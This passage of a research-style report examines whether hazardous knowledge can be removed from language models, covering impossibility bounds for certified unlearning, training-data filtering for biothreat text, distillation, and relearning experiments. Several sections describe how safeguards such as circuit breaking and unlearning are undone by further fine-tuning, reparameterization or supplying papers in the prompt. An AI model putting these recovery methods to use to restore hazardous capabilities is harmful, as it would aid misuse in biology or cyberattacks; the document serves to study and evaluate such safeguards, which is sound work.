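One of their examples is a learner that takes numbers labelled positive or negative and returns the smallest number labelled positive. If the two smallest positives are 10 and 11 in one dataset, and 10 and 90 in another, the learner returns 10 for both. After 10 is deleted, retraining gives 11 for the first dataset and 90 for the second. An unlearning procedure given only the output 10 and the request to delete 10 can't determine which answer is right, and neither can an auditor who sees only the procedure's result.

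Their lower bound on ε follows from this. The procedure has the same input in both cases, so it must produce the same distribution of results. Suppose it returns 11 half the time and 90 the other half. If a correct procedure would return the wrong one only 0.1% of the time, the probabilities differ by a factor of 500, so ε must be at least ln 500, or about 6.2, under the strictest version of their measure. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a standard classifier, the two correct results can be arbitrarily far apart, and no finite ε holds for every dataset if the procedure must also keep the model useful.

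The alternative is for the model to store more about its training data. For a learner of this kind, with 1,000 examples drawn from about a million possible positions, the ordinary output can carry as little as 10 bits about the dataset, but supporting exact deletion of up to 500 examples can require at least 5,000 bits. In a ridge regression example with 800 data points, the fitted coefficients are always zero and so carry no information, but deleting even one point exactly would need at least 158 bits.

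The bounds concern guarantees that hold for every dataset, so they don't show that unlearning fails on any particular model. They apply to gradient ascent on the forget set alone, but not to procedures that also have access to the retained data. A developer who uses gradient ascent this way therefore can't claim a general guarantee that the resulting model is close to a retrained one.

### Whether any certificate reaches a large language model

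No certificate of removal published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover a large language model. *SoK* (2026), a survey from May, still says that certified unlearning for large deep models would become possible if a barrier were overcome. Ashiq and colleagues leave text to future work, partly because text inputs are discrete. Radić and colleagues (October 2026) list contemporary architectures and large-scale training among the open problems.

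The methods developers use on language models also fall outside the theory. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) calls most of them local because they rely mainly on gradients from the forget set. Certified methods typically need more than that or restrict how the model was originally trained. The paper argues that the result of local unlearning depends on the path training took, so two models that learned the same material along different paths can respond differently to the same unlearning, and one procedure can't match retraining for both.

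The proofs are harder to use on large models. The Newton step needs the full table of the loss's second derivatives, which has 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights. Ashiq and colleagues estimate the table's effect without storing it, but a proof would still need a useful limit on the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, and nobody has one for a network of this size. Noisy fine-tuning avoids the table, but the noise has to be large enough to mask whatever distance remains between the two sets of weights.

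Differential privacy is perhaps the nearest thing to a certificate that works for language models. It limits, in advance, how much any single training example can affect the weights, and language models can be fine-tuned under it. But the limit weakens as more examples contain the same fact. If one document can change the probability of any given set of weights by a factor of at most e^ε, a hundred documents can change it by a factor of up to e^(100ε). At an ε of 0.1, a fact in one document is well protected, but a fact in a hundred documents has an effective ε of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000.

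Certified removal can process the whole forget set at once, which avoids that accumulation. But it guarantees only that the resulting model matches the retrained one, which would still contain any fact that also appears in a document the developer failed to list.

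## Models that never learned the material, and what removal leaves open

A certificate of removal compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Researchers can build the latter by removing hazardous text from the data before training. Testing such models shows how they behave without the knowledge, and how much protection its absence gives.

How well a model does depends on what a developer means by "gone". One meaning is *no trace of the data*, where the weights are what they would have been, apart from chance differences, if the forget set had never existed. Another is *no ability to answer*, where users can't get the forbidden answers from the model. A third is *difficult reacquisition*, where someone with the weights would need a lot of data, money or skill to teach the model the material. A model can meet one of these goals and fail another. For instance, users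 can learn almost nothing from the parameter that shrinks but keeps its sign, yet it retains a complete trace of the data. Flat outputs on test questions are direct evidence only about the ability to answer.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* describes a two-stage filter for text related to biological threats. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had linked to the topics of the WMDP biology questions. Removing terms that were also common in ordinary biology papers left 6,178. The first stage flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the 410 million documents in the main training set. In the second, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and returns the harmless ones to the training data. The whole process used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

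The term list caught 98.2% of the relevant documents in a labelled test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and discards every flagged document, so it also removes a lot of harmless science.

Even the strict version doesn't guarantee that no trace remains. Suppose a fact appears in 100 relevant documents and the filter has an independent 1.8% chance of missing each one. It then has only a 16% chance of catching all 100. But Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored facts well only after seeing them a hundred times or more, so one or two surviving documents may teach a model very little.

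The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models with the same architecture from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The table compares the model trained on unfiltered data with the one trained on data that passed the strict filter.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% |
| The 405 that models can answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% |
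| The other 868 | 43.2% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 questions, with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

On every multiple-choice test, the filtered model scores well above the 25% expected from guessing, although it was trained on almost none of the material. Some of that margin probably comes from comparing the options, since always picking the longest one gives the right answer 46% of the time on the full set. When the model rates each answer without the others in its prompt, its score falls to chance. Lack of practice with the format doesn't explain the filtered model's lower scores, because training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised both models' scores by only about 2 points.

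On the full set, a model of this size that never learned the material scores about 40%. An unlearned model that scores 25% on the same questions appears to have less knowledge, but the lower score doesn't make it more like a model that never learned the material.

### Further training of filtered models

For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, which redirects a model's activations on hazardous text, to the unfiltered model. Before any further changes to the weights, circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions than filtering did.

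Further training reversed that order, so a developer who chose between the two models by their multiple-choice scores would have picked the one whose safeguard was easier to undo. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered topics, more than ten times as much training as earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on the biology questions unchanged. The Wikipedia result is better evidence of what the weights held, because unrelated text can't supply missing answers, only restore suppressed ones.

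In absolute terms, 10,000 steps isn't a great obstacle. Running them took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the researchers concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more. They expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and collecting actually dangerous text might be harder still.

### The same outputs from different weights

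Filtered and unlearned models differ in behaviour as well as weights, so comparing them can't isolate what the weights contribute. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) came closer to holding behaviour fixed by using distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities.

One experiment used two small language models of the same size, one trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the other on English alone. Korean was the ability to remove, so the English-only model served as the reference for a model that had never learned it. The reference was then distilled into two students, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students came to match the reference's outputs almost exactly, on Korean text as well as English.

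Next, they trained the reference and both students on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery. The student that had started from the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at nearly the same speed. The result was similar for a model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, with retraining limited to 500 steps and about 2 million tokens.

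Matching the outputs of a model retrained without the hazardous material is a stricter standard than producing uniform outputs. But a model could meet it almost perfectly and still have weights that let it relearn the material faster than the retrained model could. A more realistic target distribution therefore wouldn't make output-based unlearning reliable.

Lee and colleagues also tested entropy maximisation itself. They trained the bilingual model to give flat predictions on Korean while keeping its English.

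| Model | Loss on English (nats per token) | Loss on Korean (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Entropy maximisation | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 |

The models use Google's Gemma 2 vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens, so an exactly uniform prediction would give a loss of 12.45 nats. The entropy-trained model came within 0.07 nats of that. The gradient-difference model's loss was far higher than uniform guessing would give, which means it was confidently wrong.

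The entropy-trained model regained Korean quickly, even though its predictions were nearly uniform. A student that started from random weights and learned only to copy those predictions regained it substantially more slowly. In some of these experiments, distilled students relearned about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Lee and colleagues show the recovery only as curves, so the size of the difference is hard to state as a single number.

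This is the most direct evidence on whether maximal uncertainty certifies removal from a language model. Two models gave almost the same flat outputs, yet one relearned the ability much faster. The student and the filtered model also supply the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from tests of relearning speed. However, the models were tiny, with 100 million parameters for the language task, and knowing Korean is very different from knowing a list of facts. The retraining data also contained the forgotten ability, so the test measured relearning speed, not whether the model could recover answers missing from that data.

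### Why copying the outputs helps

The data processing inequality helps explain why the student forgets more thoroughly. The teacher's weights affect the student only through the teacher's outputs, so the student can't contain more information about the forbidden answers than those outputs and the distillation text provide. Flat outputs are therefore better evidence that the knowledge is absent from a freshly initialized student trained on them than that it is absent from the teacher.

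A test limited to forbidden questions still can't certify that the copy lacks the forbidden material. The distillation text in these experiments included Korean documents and multiplication problems with their answers. The outputs on all the other text would also have to reveal nothing about the forbidden material, and the test doesn't check those outputs.

Distilling into random weights takes roughly as much computation as training a model from scratch. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues propose damaging the unlearned model by shrinking all its weights and adding some noise, then repairing it by distillation from the undamaged version. More damage makes the model more resistant to relearning but requires more repair. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting matched a model trained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation.

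Lee and colleagues got weaker results than on their small models when they applied the method to Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, after unlearning WMDP material. Resistance to relearning improved, but accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 49% with mild damage, and to 25%, which is chance, with the amount of damage that had worked well on the small models. They suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as many tokens as its original training.

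### No information and one step to recovery

A model with no trace of the hazardous data could still learn it quickly. Rosati and colleagues prove this with a model that has one parameter, a. The input X is +1 or −1, the model outputs aX, and the harmful task is to output X. The developer releases the model with a = 0. Its output is 0 for every input, which gives no information about the correct label, and no harmful data was used to set a.

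Someone now trains the model on the harmful task with squared-error loss. Because X² is always 1, the loss on any example is

½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

Its slope at a = 0 is −1, so one step of gradient descent with step size 1 moves a to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1, where the model is right every time. A guarantee based only on how much information the released model holds therefore can't rule out recovery in one step.

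The training example taught this model that the label equals the input. The step was quick because the input already contained everything else the task needed. So the proof shows that a model with no trace of the material can still learn it quickly, but it doesn't show hidden answers coming back. If the forbidden knowledge is a list of unrelated facts, a model with no trace of them can't supply them, so whoever trains it has to find each one elsewhere. A skill that builds on things the model already does well might need only a few examples.

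### The same function in other parameters

Two models with identical outputs can also learn at different speeds if their weights differ. Suppose the output is abX, with two parameters, a and b, instead of one. The output is 0 for every input whether the model starts at a = 0 and b = 1 or at a = 0 and b = 0.1. One training step on the harmful task moves the first model to a = 1 and b = 1, which solves the task. The same step moves the second model only to a = 0.1 and b = 0.1, where the product is 0.01. If both parameters start at 0, the gradient is zero for both, so gradient descent never changes them.

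Large networks allow similar changes, which leave every output the same. Rosati and colleagues made such changes to the unfiltered and strictly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, then trained them on 1,173 of the WMDP biology questions, keeping 100 for testing. The table gives the accuracies after 293 updates.

| Model | Training questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
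| Filtered, re-expressed | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, re-expressed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Re-expressing the filtered model removed the entire gap between it and the unfiltered model on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues describe the filtered models' resistance as "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

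That claim is stronger than their results support. They ran each version three times with the training data in a different order, and used a single budget of 293 updates, compared with up to 10,000 steps in the original study. Accuracy on the training questions measures how fast a model absorbs the answers it is given. On the test questions, the unfiltered model stayed 6 points ahead, but with only 100 questions, this could be chance. The set also included questions that models can answer from the options alone, so part of the filtered model's gain may be better guessing. They also did not try re-expressing the unfiltered model to learn *faster*, as an attacker would, which might have restored its lead. Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget.

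The experiment does show that relearning speed is an unreliable measure of what the weights contain. Another of their tests makes the same point with BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that had learned to sort certain news articles and then undergone unlearning. In one run, it took 280 updates to recover, but only 25 after they re-expressed the same function. A copy that had never been taught the task learned it in about 75, faster than the unlearned model's average of 252. (That copy was much worse at the retained task, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

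Part of the bilingual model's head start in Korean could also come from the arrangement of the weights. Trying ten learning rates guards against the simplest form of this problem, but not every form.

### Permitted data and prompts

A capable model may be able to work out some of the contents of filtered documents from the data that remains. For example, it could infer the World Health Organization's founding year from a mention of the organization's fiftieth anniversary. Rosati and colleagues point out that excluding a harmful dataset makes the weights independent of that dataset, but safe data and general features can still support the harmful task.

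The experiments with filtered models give little evidence about how far such inference could go, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size and scored about 45% on MMLU. A much stronger model trained on the same filtered text might answer more of the biology questions by reasoning.

A user can also put the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, but models with circuit breaking did not. Using filtering and circuit breaking together covered the weaknesses of both, but an attack that combined further training with the abstracts succeeded against every model tested.

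Suppressing a subject can therefore stop a model from using a hazardous passage that somebody supplies, which ignorance of the subject can't do. Training for flat outputs on hazardous text might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't include a model trained that way. How much this matters depends on the passage. Someone who already has a paper can read it without a model, though a model might explain it or combine it with other papers.

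The ability to use supplied text can even be useful to a company that hosts a filtered model. The company could connect the model to a database of sensitive biology only for approved researchers.

### Tests before releasing weights

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested whether extensive further training could restore hazardous capabilities. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, OpenAI trained the model with access to web browsing, so the test also covered knowledge from outside the weights. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" risk level in both areas.

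OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compares the two models with other open models. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This kind of test estimates what a well-equipped attacker could get the model to do, which is closer to what matters for misuse than whether the weights contain hazardous knowledge. If the attack fails, a better one might still succeed. OpenAI had an advantage over most attackers because it used its own training systems and knew the model well. But published weights will still be available when training methods improve.

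Some commercial developers also use filtering. *Deep Ignorance* lists several leading companies that had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by mid-2025, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI was more open about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

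The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next, and would have risen by 57.5 without the removal. Most of the gain remained, probably because finding and exploiting software flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. For an ability like this, deleting the documents about attacks removes only a small part of what an attacker needs.

The removal probably also came late in training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the changes made in post-training. If so, the new model's weights could still contain whatever K3 learned about cyberattacks from its pretraining data. Unlike the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, K3.1 Pro would then have seen the material but had less practice using it. The model scored 81% as Moonshot tested it, but that score doesn't show how much further training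 someone would need to recover the other 9.5 points.
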